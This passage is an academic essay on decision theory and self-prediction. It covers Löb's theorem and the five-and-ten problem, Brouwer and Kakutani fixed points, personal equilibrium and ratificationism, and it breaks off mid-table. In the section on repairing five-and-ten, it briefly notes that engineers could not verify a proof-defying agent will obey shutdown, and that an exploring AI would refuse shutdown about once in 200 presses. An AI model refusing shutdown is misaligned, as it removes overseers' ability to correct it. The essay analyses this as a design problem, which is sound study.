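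Joyce does share one of Levi's restrictions. He says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A." Yet an agent with the conforming objective has every reason to think this way, because A is worth more to it the more confidently it expects to take A. Liu and Price ask what is supposed to be absurd about doing something to prove one's own prediction right. They answer that, during deliberation, the agent's probability for A comes from its reasons for A, so it can't be one of those reasons. They make an exception for an agent that remembers a prediction it made before it began to deliberate. That prediction is an ordinary fact about the past, and the agent can care about it like any other fact.

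### Control as tracking

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, looks for a middle position by asking what it takes for an agent to see an act as under its control. In his example, Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. He wants to fight if Apollo comes alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in, and a prophet may tell him whether she will. If the choice is his, learning that Artemis will join should lower the probability he assigns to fighting to 0. If the news made fighting less desirable but didn't change that probability, he would be more like a spectator.

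In general, Herrmann says that an agent with complete control over a set of alternatives meets two conditions:

1. For each alternative, there is something the agent might learn that would make it the most desirable one, and learning this would raise its probability to 1.
2. Nothing the agent might learn would make an alternative the most desirable without also raising its probability to 1.

Under partial control, the probability only has to rise. Herrmann's example is a runner who may give up on a marathon even after deciding to run it, a case Vavova uses in replying to Hájek. Herrmann treats the conditions as necessary for control and leaves open whether they are sufficient. The contrarian objective fails the condition for complete control, because raising the probability of A to 1 makes B the better action.

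On this account, each side is partly right. While Hyperion waits for the prophecy, he is uncertain and has a probability for each act. Once he has learned everything relevant, he is certain what he will do and, as Levi argued, has nothing left to decide. But this means Hyperion never reaches a moment at which he could really have done otherwise. Joyce and Hájek don't accept this consequence. They hold that an act can still be available to an agent that is certain it won't perform it. Herrmann regards this as adding a power that doesn't belong in the agent's own picture of the world.

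### Acts of probability zero

Certainty also causes a technical problem for EDT. To evaluate A, the agent needs the probability of each result X given A, which the textbooks define as

P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A).

The formula works even if the agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it will do A. But if P(A) is 0, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the expected utility of A is undefined. An agent that is sure it will take $5 when it could take $10 therefore cannot discover that $10 would be better.

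Hájek would treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by this ratio, and Rabinowicz suggests that EDT could similarly do without probabilities for acts. This allows A to have a value but doesn't determine what that value is. The rules of probability place almost no limits on how likely each outcome is given an act that the agent is certain it won't perform, so the value has to come from something else, such as knowledge of what the act would cause. CDT uses that knowledge directly and has less trouble with acts of probability zero. According to Hájek, though, CDT also needs probabilities for acts when the agent's choice is correlated with the circumstances that determine what the choice would cause.

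### Löb's theorem

A program that knows its own code may be able to prove what it will do, which is certainty of a stricter kind. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that has surprising consequences for such a program. In words, if a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove that statement. The theorem applies to any standard system that can handle basic arithmetic, since arithmetic is enough to describe the system's own proofs. With □P for "P is provable," it becomes:

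If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove. It therefore can't accept □P → P for every statement, even though doing so seems to require only that it trust its own proofs.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

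1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Putting the two together yields P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can now prove that L is provable, and with step 2 this gives a proof of P.

Consider a program that searches for a proof that it will do A, does A if it finds one, and otherwise does B. If "the program does A" is provable, a long enough search will find the proof, and the program will do A. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the program does A. (A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers programs that have to stop searching at some point, provided the limit is high enough.)

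This resembles Joyce's self-fulfilling belief, except that the program can't choose which belief to adopt, as Joyce's agent can. If its proof system could show that a proof of A would lead to A and that a proof of B would lead to B, the system would prove that the program does both. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* raises the same worry, that an agent with many self-fulfilling beliefs might have to accept contradictory ones.

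### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rule that determines its payoff. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets x, and if it takes the ten, it gets y." The agent takes the five if the program finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten. This agent ends up taking the five, even though the procedure seems like a safe way to get the ten.

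Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P is provable. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
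5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, which means that it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. "If it takes the ten, it gets 0" is true because the agent never takes the ten. Its mistake is to use a statement about what does happen to judge what would happen if it chose differently. An agent that acted on the first comparison it proved might do better here, because the correct comparison has a very short proof. In a more complicated world, the correct comparison may not come first.

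### Two repairs

One repair is to have the agent, before it compares the bills, look for a proof that it won't take one of them, and take that bill at once if it finds such a proof. This breaks the argument at step 2. The agent knows that anyone who takes the ten gets 10, so if it could prove P, it could also prove that it won't take the ten. It would then take the ten, which would make P false. If the agent's proof system proves only true statements, it therefore can't prove P, the new rule never applies, and the agent takes the ten.

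The drawback is that the agent can't prove in advance what it will do, even when knowing would be useful. Engineers who rely on the same proof system can't prove it either, at least not with a proof short enough for the agent to find, so they couldn't verify in this way that it will obey a shutdown command. The agent also has to search far enough beyond its search for comparisons when it looks for proofs about its own action, or it might find P without noticing what P implies. And if its axioms contain a mistake, it might prove that it will not take some disastrous action and then take that action because of the proof. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that a free agent may be unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about it, and even if it doesn't choose at random. An agent that defies proofs about itself is unpredictable in this way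 to anyone limited to the agent's own methods of proof.

The other repair is occasional random exploration. Suppose that, with probability 0.01, the agent ignores its calculations and tosses a coin to choose a bill. It then has at least a 0.005 probability of taking each bill, so EDT can evaluate both, and the agent can't prove that it won't take the ten. It takes the five by accident about once in 200 choices, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents per choice. The same rate of exploration would be unacceptable if one of the options were catastrophic, such as driving off a bridge.

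An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration. In the Newcomb objective, suppose the agent takes both boxes except when exploration makes it take one. The prediction matches this policy, so p is 0.005. Taking one box then yields 10p = 0.05, and taking both yields 5.05. The agent concludes that taking one box is much worse, although always taking one box would yield 10. It has learned only the value of taking one box when it is predicted to take both.

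Neither repair gives the agent a general account of what would happen if it acted differently. Functional decision theory (FDT) needs such an account, because an agent using it must consider what would follow if its decision function had a different output. Reflective oracles avoid some of the difficulty by answering certain questions at random.

### What a self-prediction term has to assume

An objective with a self-prediction term needs a prediction that stays fixed while the agent compares its actions. If the term concerns a later choice, as in the shutdown corrections, even Levi allows the agent to have the probability it needs. If the term concerns the present choice, the designers can use a prediction that the agent recorded before deliberating, or one made by a separate part of the system, as in the phone assistant. This answers Liu and Price's objection, but the accuracy of the recorded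 prediction is a further assumption.

The objective also has to assign a payoff to every action at every prediction, including actions that the agent is certain it won't take. At the conforming objective's solution, p = 0, the agent is sure to take B, but checking that B is better still requires a payoff for A. The objective defines that payoff as 2p. An agent that had to calculate it by conditioning on A would divide by zero, and one that relied on proofs about its own behavior could prove any value for A's payoff.

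Designers can therefore write these payoffs into the objective, as the formula does, or take them from a model of what each action would cause. They could instead use exploration to keep every action possible, but then no self-prediction of exactly 0 or 1 could be accurate. With the exploration rate above and two options, an AI meant to accept shutdown would refuse at least once in every 200 button presses on average.

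## When does a consistent self-prediction exist, and what if there are several?

Once an objective assigns a payoff to every action at every prediction, we can determine mathematically whether any prediction comes true. Two theorems from the first half of the twentieth century cover most cases. Both concern the agent's response, which is the probability that the agent takes an action when it starts from a given prediction.

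### Brouwer's theorem

If each prediction p leads to exactly one resulting probability, f(p), then a prediction is consistent when f(p) = p, which is where the graph of f meets the diagonal. The graph can't start below the diagonal at p = 0 or end above it at p = 1, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. So if the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at least one consistent prediction exists.

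Around 1910, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that the same is true for any finite list of probabilities. Let K be the set of predictions the agent can make, and suppose that K is a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set of lists of n numbers. Then

if f: K → K is continuous, there is a p\* in K with f(p\*) = p\*.

Each condition rules out a different way of having no solution:

- A continuous response changes only a little when the prediction changes a little. Without this condition, the graph could jump over the diagonal.
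- A convex set contains every mixture of its members. If an agent could predict only 0 or 1 and always did the opposite, it would always be wrong. Convexity adds the values in between.
- A closed set includes its own boundary. Suppose an agent refuses to give any action a probability of 0, and its response is f(p) = p/2. The only number that equals half of itself is 0, which the agent has excluded.
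- A bounded set doesn't go on forever. Probabilities always meet this condition, but other predictions may not. A worker who always produces one unit more than she predicted can never predict her output correctly.

The theorem doesn't reveal how many solutions there are or how to find them.

### A sentence that no probability fits

An agent that knows its own probabilities can't assign an accurate one to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2." If the probability x that it assigns is below 1/2, the sentence is true, so x should have been 1. If x is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false, so x should have been 0. As a function of x, the accurate probability drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 without passing through the values in between, so it never equals x.

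A slightly less exact sentence has a solution. Suppose a meter measures x, the probability the agent assigns to the sentence, with a random error uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01, and the sentence is "the meter reads below 1/2." The chance that the sentence is true is 1 when x is below 0.49, 0 when x is above 0.51, and (0.51 − x)/0.02 in between. This chance falls steeply but continuously, and it equals x at x = 1/2, where the sentence is true half the time.

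Another repair keeps the exact threshold but uses a fair coin flip to determine whether the sentence is true when x is exactly 1/2. The agent can then accurately assign the sentence a probability of 1/2.

Neither repair makes the solution easy to reach. With the meter, an agent might start at x = 0.501 and repeatedly replace its probability with the resulting chance that the sentence is true. Its probability would move to 0.45, then to 1, then to 0, and would keep alternating between 1 and 0 forever.

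### Kakutani's theorem and the contrarian objective

An agent that picks the best action doesn't quite fit Brouwer's theorem, because when two actions tie, any mixture of them is equally good. The response at a tie is a set of probabilities, not a single one. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to such cases in 1941. Let F(p) be the set of responses to p, and let K be as before. Then

if every F(p) is a nonempty, convex subset of K and F has a closed graph, there is a p\* in K with p\* ∈ F(p\*).

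A closed graph means that if predictions p₁, p₂, … approach p, and their respective responses q₁, q₂, … approach q, then q is a response to p.

For the contrarian objective, F(p) is {1} when p is below 1/2, {0} when p is above 1/2, and the whole interval [0, 1] when p is 1/2. The graph runs along the top, drops straight down at 1/2 and continues along the bottom, so it crosses the diagonal at p = 1/2.

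The two conditions on F explain why this solution needs an agent that can randomize and doesn't always break ties the same way. If the agent can't randomize, F(1/2) contains only 0 and 1, so it isn't convex. If the agent always breaks ties in favor of A, F(1/2) contains only 1, and the graph of F isn't closed, because predictions just above 1/2 have the response 0 but 1/2 itself does not.

When an agent has finitely many actions and can mix them freely, continuous payoffs are enough to meet Kakutani's conditions. If the payoffs jump, a consistent prediction may not exist even when the agent can randomize. Suppose p is the predicted probability of A, and A has a payoff of 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while B always has a payoff of 1/2. A is better when p is below 1/2 and B is better from 1/2 upward, so the two never tie and the agent has no reason to mix them. Like the self-refuting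 sentence, this objective has no solution. A self-prediction term with a sharp threshold, such as a bonus that starts at a certain predicted probability, can cause the same problem.

### Psychological games

Economists have worked on objectives of this kind since the 1980s. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions.

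Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she disappoints the driver. She has M dollars and tips t. If the driver expected a tip of τ and gets less, she loses θ units of utility for each missing dollar:

utility = (M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0).

If θ is above 1, the guilt from each dollar she holds back outweighs the benefit of keeping it, so she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. Any tip, from nothing to all the money in her wallet, is therefore consistent with a correct expectation. She would be happiest if the driver expected nothing, but she can't choose what the driver expects.

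The 1989 theory covered only beliefs that players hold before the game starts. It also let a player's utility depend on her beliefs about other players' strategies but not about her own, as Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) note in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. Later versions dropped both restrictions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call a plan rational if every action the player expects to take with positive probability is best given all her beliefs, including her belief that she will follow the plan. A plan can guide her behavior without binding it, so she must still want to carry it out when the time comes.

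### Personal equilibrium

Kőszegi and Rabin study people who compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. They define a personal equilibrium as a plan that is best given the expectations it creates.

Suppose a shopper is considering a pair of shoes worth 100 to her, and she knows the price, m, in advance. Besides the ordinary value of the shoes and the money, she feels gains and losses relative to what she expected, separately for shoes and for money. A gain of x adds a further x to her utility, and a loss of x subtracts a further 3x.

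If she expected to buy, then buying brings no surprises and gives her 100 − m. Not buying feels like losing the shoes and gaining the money, so it gives her −300 + m. Buying is at least as good if

100 − m ≥ −300 + m, which means m ≤ 200.

If she expected not to buy, then not buying gives her 0. Buying gives her the ordinary 100 − m, a gain of 100 in shoes and a loss of 3m in money, which add up to 200 − 4m. Not buying is at least as good if

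200 − 4m ≤ 0, which means m ≥ 50.

Both plans are therefore consistent at prices between 50 and 200. At a price of 150, for example, a shopper who expected to buy does buy and ends up with −50, because backing out would leave her with −150.

Between the two limits, she can also consistently plan to randomize. If she expects to buy with probability q, buying and not buying are equally good when q = (2m − 100)/(100 + m). The table shows what each consistent plan is worth to her at four prices.

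| Price | Buy | Don't buy | Randomize (probability of buying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | not consistent | none |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | −73 (1/3) |
| 150 | −50 | 0 | −120 (4/5) |
| 250 | not consistent | 0 | none |

Randomizing is the worst of the three because she is often surprised, and her losses hurt more than her gains please her.

Kőszegi and Rabin call the consistent plan with the highest expected utility the preferred personal equilibrium. In this example, that plan is to buy the shoes only at prices up to 100. A shopper who felt no gains or losses would do the same, and Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the two choices always match when nothing is uncertain. Under plain personal equilibrium, a shopper who does feel gains and losses might pay 190 for the shoes or turn them down at 60.

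### What economists have proved about existence

Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium exists whenever the person can randomize among her options. The proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many possible outcomes. The set of options is compact, so there is always a best one. Randomizing makes the set of best choices convex, and continuous utility gives the closed graph that the theorem requires. The same proof implies that a preferred personal equilibrium exists.

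The ability to randomize is essential. One of Kőszegi's examples can describe the basketball player recovering from knee surgery, who has four ways to spend her recovery. Each row of the table shows her utility from each option when she expected to choose the option named at the left.

| She expected to | Use a trainer | Train hard alone | Not train | Train halfheartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a trainer | 12 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
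| Train hard alone | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Not train | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Train halfheartedly | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

If she expects to use a trainer, she would rather train hard alone. If she expects that, she would rather train halfheartedly, and if she expects to train halfheartedly or not at all, she would rather use a trainer. So no definite plan is consistent, but a mixture is a solution if the utility of an uncertain expectation is the average of the rows. When she expects each of the three kinds of training with probability 1/3, all three are worth 12 and not training is worth about 11.3.

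Options she doesn't use can also change the solution. Without the trainer, her only consistent definite plan is not to train. If she can hire the trainer but can't train halfheartedly, her only consistent definite plan is to train hard alone. She doesn't hire the trainer, but having the option keeps her from getting stuck expecting not to train.

Existence is harder to prove for long sequences of choices under uncertainty. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, study an investor who trades over several periods in a market where trading can't remove every risk. The investor compares her final wealth with what the same strategy would have earned in an independent copy of the market. They prove that both personal equilibria and preferred personal equilibria exist if prices respond continuously to bounded random shocks and always have some chance of moving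 appreciably in either direction.

The investor doesn't need to randomize, because the utility curve bends so that each expectation has exactly one best strategy, which varies continuously with the expectation. Carassus and Rásonyi can therefore use a theorem related to Brouwer's. Their proof also requires the feeling of gain or loss to change smoothly around zero. The weight on the shopper's feelings jumps from 3 to 1 there, so the proof doesn't cover an investor with feelings like hers. Personal equilibria are not unique in general, and whether preferred ones are unique is an open question.

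### A leap across a chasm

The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a case in which every self-prediction is consistent. A man is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes with probability x that he will make it, his chance of making it is exactly x. The response is f(x) = x, so its whole graph lies on the diagonal. His prediction is accurate whether he is 10% or 99% confident.

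He can't use his evidence to choose a level of confidence, since each level creates evidence in its own favor. If he wants to reach the other side, he has an excellent practical reason to be certain that he will, but a belief's usefulness is not normally a reason to think it is true.

### Choosing among solutions

The obvious rule is to choose the best solution, as preferred personal equilibrium does. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that people are free to make any plan they will actually follow. This is convincing for a shopper who thinks about a purchase well in advance, but less so once her expectations are set. If the price is 150 and she already expects to buy, the best plan is to stay home, but switching to it now would leave her 100 worse off than buying. Kőszegi mentions this kind of obstacle as a reason not to assume that people always reach their preferred equilibrium. The rule also requires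 the agent to know all the solutions.

An agent can avoid that search by starting from some prediction, finding the best action, predicting that action instead, and repeating until the prediction stops changing. With the conforming objective, it ends up at p = 1 if it starts above 1/3 and at p = 0 if it starts below. An agent that starts at 0.3 therefore gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2.

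The shopper ends up buying if her initial prediction of buying is above the probability at which she would randomize, which is 1/3 at a price of 80 and 4/5 at a price of 150. If she starts at 1/2, she buys at any price below 100. The preferred equilibrium recommends the same, but this agreement is a coincidence. Suppose option A is worth 4p, where p is the predicted probability of taking A, and option B is always worth 3. An agent that starts at 1/2 compares 2 with 3 and keeps taking B, although consistently taking A would be worth 4.

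Stability is a third possible criterion. A solution is stable if the agent returns to it after a small error in its prediction. This rules out the shopper's randomized plan, which Kőszegi and Rabin also call unstable. At a price of 80, if she expects to buy with a probability even slightly above 1/3, she strictly prefers to buy. But both definite plans are stable, so she still has to choose between them.

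In other cases, requiring stability rules out too much. If an agent with the contrarian objective predicts 0.51 and always switches completely to the best action, its prediction jumps to 0, then to 1, and never returns to 1/2, the only solution. If the agent adjusts its prediction gradually, it moves back toward 1/2, so whether the solution is stable depends on how the agent adjusts. In the leap example, after a small change in the man's confidence, the new level is also accurate, so he neither returns to the old level nor moves farther from it.

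Sometimes uncertainty makes a rule for choosing among self-predictions unnecessary. Suppose the shopper thinks the shoes will be free with probability q and will otherwise cost more than she would ever pay. She then expects to get them with probability q, whatever she would like to expect. If the shop unexpectedly offers them at an intermediate price, she will pay up to 50 + 50q, which is 60 at q = 0.2 and 90 at q = 0.8. Her limit rises with q because the more she counted on having the shoes, the more it hurts to go without them. Kőszegi and Rabin report that enough uncertainty about the price leaves only one personal equilibrium.

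Even a unique solution can be bad. Suppose the shoes are equally likely to cost 0 or 50, and the shopper now feels losses nine times as strongly as gains. The only consistent plan is to buy at either price. On average, the shoes are worth 75 more than she pays. But a quarter of the time she pays 50 and compares it with paying nothing, which feels like a loss of 450, and a quarter of the time she pays nothing and compares it with paying 50, which feels like a gain of 50. These feelings lower the plan's value by an average of 100, to −25. Never buying, and expecting not to, would be worth 0, but she can't expect that because she knows she would take the shoes if they were free. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that a sufficiently loss-averse shopper would be better off if she couldn't buy the shoes at all.

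*The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos, 1996) finds the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where the extra option of taking both boxes leaves the agent worse off because it changes what the predictor expects. In the Newcomb objective, having that option lowers the agent's payoff from 10 to 5.

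## Must a rational choice survive the agent's predicting it?

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for single decisions that resembles personal equilibrium. The agent imagines having made a final decision to perform an act and works out what it would then believe. The decision is ratifiable if, given those beliefs, the act is still at least as good as every alternative. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Ratificationism is the view that a rational choice must pass this test.

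### What Jeffrey hoped to gain

Jeffrey's theory of choice, evidential decision theory (EDT), makes no use of causation. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but Jeffrey thought the agent should take both. He hoped that ratifiability would lead EDT to recommend both boxes without bringing in causation.

Jeffrey's solution separates deciding on an act from performing it. An agent that has decided to take one box might still take both, perhaps by accident. Jeffrey assumed that the predictor's forecast is linked to the decision, and that a later accident is no further evidence about the forecast. The table shows the expected payoff of each act after each decision, supposing the predictor foresees decisions with 90% reliability.

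| The agent decided on | Chance of the million | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Both boxes | 10% | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Ordinary EDT compares 900,000 with 101,000 and recommends taking one box. Jeffrey's test compares the two acts within each row, where taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

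### When the accident is informative

Jeffrey had doubts about this solution before the 1983 edition came out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had pointed out a problem with it, using the example of two prisoners who think so alike that each expects the other to decide as he does. If both confess, each serves 4 years. If neither does, each serves 1 year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10 years.

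Jeffrey thought each prisoner should confess, and his test gives the same answer as long as the accidents that could keep the prisoners from carrying out their decisions are independent. But suppose an accident that stopped one prisoner from confessing would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who has decided to confess would then see his own silence as a sign that both will stay silent and serve only 1 year, so confessing would fail the test and staying silent would pass.

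Sobel finds this version hard to believe, since a stroke or a speeding truck would rarely strike both prisoners at once. His own counterexample involves a man in a cinema who is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. The man also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that he will go to buy some only if the message influences him. He should stay in his seat. But if he decided to stay and then found himself going, he would conclude that there was popcorn. Deciding to stay therefore fails Jeffrey's test, while deciding to go passes it.

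### A causal version of the test

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, uses a definition that doesn't depend on accidents. Let U(B | A) be the average result that B would cause, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have if it learned that it was going to do A. Then

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

This is the same as testing whether a prediction of A comes true when the agent acts on it. The test is no longer purely evidential, because the agent has to know which facts its act can't influence. Skyrms points out that an agent with this knowledge could apply causal decision theory (CDT) instead. He thinks ratifiability matters for other reasons, including what we can learn from it about deliberation and games.

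The new definition doesn't settle the popcorn case, since going and staying both satisfy it. But it does allow ratifiability to be added to CDT as an extra requirement, and most of the later debate is about this version.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978) retell the old story of Death in Damascus. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

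In their version, Death works from an appointment book based on very good predictions, and the man knows this. He dies if the book lists the city where he will be, and otherwise he survives. If he expects to go to Aleppo, the book probably lists Aleppo, so he would do better to stay in Damascus. The same reasoning favors Aleppo if he expects to stay, so neither city is ratifiable.

If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, this is the contrarian objective, so going to each of the two cities with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. The man can do this by tossing a fair coin, provided that Death can't foresee how it will land.

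### Deliberation in small steps

Skyrms also studied how an agent might reach such a balance by gradually adjusting its self-prediction. The agent becomes slightly more confident that it will do whichever act now looks better, revises its beliefs about what the predictor has foreseen, and compares the acts again.

One of his examples is the Mean Demon, which punishes an agent for doing what the demon predicted. The agent loses 50 if it does act 1 and the demon predicted act 1, loses 100 if it does act 2 and the demon predicted act 2, and otherwise loses nothing. If the agent thinks it will do act 1 with probability p, act 1 is worth −50p and act 2 is worth −100(1 − p). Suppose p rises by 0.002 for every unit by which act 1 is better than act 2.

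| Round | p | Value of act 1 | Value of act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −25.0 | −50.0 |
| 2 | 0.550 | −27.5 | −45.0 |
| 3 | 0.585 | −29.3 | −41.5 |
| 4 | 0.610 | −30.5 | −39.1 |
| Limit | 0.667 | −33.3 | −33.3 |

Each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to 2/3, where the two acts are equally good. The agent ends up undecided between them.

### Ratifiable choices and games

The man and Death are in effect playing Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Neither player can safely settle on a side, but if both toss their coins, neither can gain by doing something else. The pair of tosses is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each player's toss is also ratifiable.

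The philosopher William Harper used this connection to defend ratificationism. Some choices are ratifiable only if the agent can randomize, but Harper thought this was no more of a defect than the fact that some games have an equilibrium only if the players can randomize. According to *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (Weirich, 1986), Harper's rule is to discard every option that isn't ratifiable and take the best of the rest, judged by the agent's beliefs just before it acts.

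Skyrms gives a deeper reason for the connection. Suppose an agent is about to receive some news, and it knows that it will then take the best act and how it will break ties. This agent must already be certain that it will do something ratifiable. If A is best after every piece of news that would lead the agent to do A, then A is also best given only that one of those pieces has arrived. For this agent, supposing that one of them has arrived is the same as supposing that it will do A, so A is ratifiable.

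In a game, a player's news may be about what the other players will do. If every player has this kind of self-knowledge, none would want to change their act after privately hearing which one they were going to choose. The game theorist Robert Aumann used such reasoning in 1987 to derive correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices may depend on related private signals. If the players also agree on the probabilities and already know what they will do, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

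This self-knowledge is more demanding than it seems. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must be certain from the start that it will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. In the Mean Demon problem, an agent that can't randomize can't have this self-knowledge, because neither act is ratifiable. An agent that doesn't know how it will break ties can still know that it will choose a best act, but only if its probabilities for the two acts are exactly 2/3 and 1/3.

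### Why regret might count against a choice

Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, thinks supporters of CDT should accept the requirement. Otherwise the theory could permit an act even when the agent knows, as it chooses, that another act is sure to be better. An agent that evaluates its acts using only the beliefs it had before deliberating ignores its newer knowledge of what it is about to do.

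In an example from Schwarz's 2014 post *Back to ratificationism?*, an agent may open either a white box or a black box. If a predictor foresaw that the agent would open the black box, she put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black one. If she foresaw that the agent would open the white box, she put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white one.

An undecided agent values the white box at about $500,000 and the black one at $501. But if it decides on white, it learns that the white box almost certainly holds $1. EDT recommends the black box, because an agent that chooses black can expect $2 and one that chooses white can expect $1. The agent then opens the black box while knowing that the white one holds a million dollars and that its choice can't affect what the boxes contain. Schwarz finds this as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and concludes that the agent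 should remain undecided. The two boxes are equally good when the agent's probability of choosing black is about 1 in 1,000, and each is then worth about $999.

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius agree that some deliberations should end in such a balance. The agent will still do something, and it may regret whatever it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act, while Joyce does not. Joyce requires only that the agent first use all the information that deliberation makes freely available.

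Brad Armendt defends a simpler view in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. CDT evaluates an act by the agent's beliefs at the time, so its recommendation may change as the agent thinks, and Armendt doesn't see this as a problem for the theory. If an agent facing the Mean Demon had to act in the third round, it would choose act 1. It might then wish it had chosen act 2, but CDT would still have recommended an act.

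### A ratifiable choice that is clearly worse

Suppose the agent with the white and black boxes can also leave both closed and receive 1 cent. If the predictor foresaw this choice, she left both boxes empty. Leaving them closed is then ratifiable, because opening an empty box would earn nothing. It is also the only ratifiable act if the agent can't randomize or remain undecided. Yet if the predictor had foreseen the agent opening either box, opening it would have earned at least a dollar. *Back to ratificationism?* adapts this case from an earlier one by Skyrms.

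Weirich thinks examples like this show that a rational choice need not be ratifiable. He also thinks that Harper's rule relies on outdated beliefs. Suppose an agent with the conforming objective is nearly sure, just before acting, that it will take B. Harper's rule then favors B, even though predicting A and then taking it would be worth twice as much.

Weirich's alternative has two steps:

1. Reject an option only if, supposing the agent takes it, another option would be better and no chain of improvements leads from that other option back to the first.
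2. Among the options that remain, take the one that is worth most to an agent that has chosen it.

With the white and black boxes, an agent that supposes it will open the white box prefers the black one, and an agent that supposes it will open the black box prefers the white one. These preferences form a cycle, so neither rules out an option. Leaving both boxes closed also survives the first step. The second step compares $1 for white, $2 for black and 1 cent for leaving both closed, so an agent that can't randomize opens the black box.

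In Newcomb's problem, an agent that supposes it will take one box prefers to take both, and no further preference leads it back to taking one. Weirich's rule therefore rejects taking one box. He proves that at least one option survives the rule's first step in every problem with finitely many options, so the rule always gives an answer in those problems. But Schwarz's objection to EDT also applies to this rule, since the agent still opens the black box while knowing that the million is in the white one.

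### When indecision isn't stable either

*Back to ratificationism?* suggests a different solution. If an agent's real options are its decisions rather than its outward acts, then remaining undecided should also count as an option. This gives the agent a ratifiable choice worth about $999, much better than 1 cent.

Schwarz later found a gap in this solution. Skyrms's model gives indecision the average value of the acts it might lead to, which is wrong if the predictor can foresee how the indecision will end. If Death always knows which city an undecided man will end up in, then indecision means certain death. The man doesn't know which city that is, so deciding outright on either one seems to offer an even chance of survival. Indecision is therefore unstable, and neither city is ratifiable.

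Suppose also that Death foresees straight decisions only 60% of the time. The man should presumably pick a city, which gives him a 40% chance of survival. But once he has picked it, he will believe that the other city would have given him a 60% chance.

In a comment on the post, J. Dmitri Gallow objected to treating indecision as a third option alongside the two cities. The calculation would then give that option a probability of 0 and each city a probability of 1/2. But an agent with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz replied that indecision can be a solution without being an extra option, as long as its value includes any penalty it brings.

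For an objective with a self-prediction term, the average is the right value if the agent predicts only its own probabilities. If it can also predict how its coin will land, a mixed solution may lose its appeal in the same way.

Schwarz's hardest case adds the god Dionysos and a third city, Homs. Dionysos has probably foreseen where the traveler will go, even if the traveler is undecided. He arranges a mildly unpleasant welcome in Aleppo or Damascus if he foresaw the traveler going to either. If he foresaw the traveler going to Homs, he releases a deadly gas in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god tortures anyone who comes to Homs.

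| The traveler goes to | Dionysos foresaw Aleppo | Dionysos foresaw Damascus | Dionysos foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

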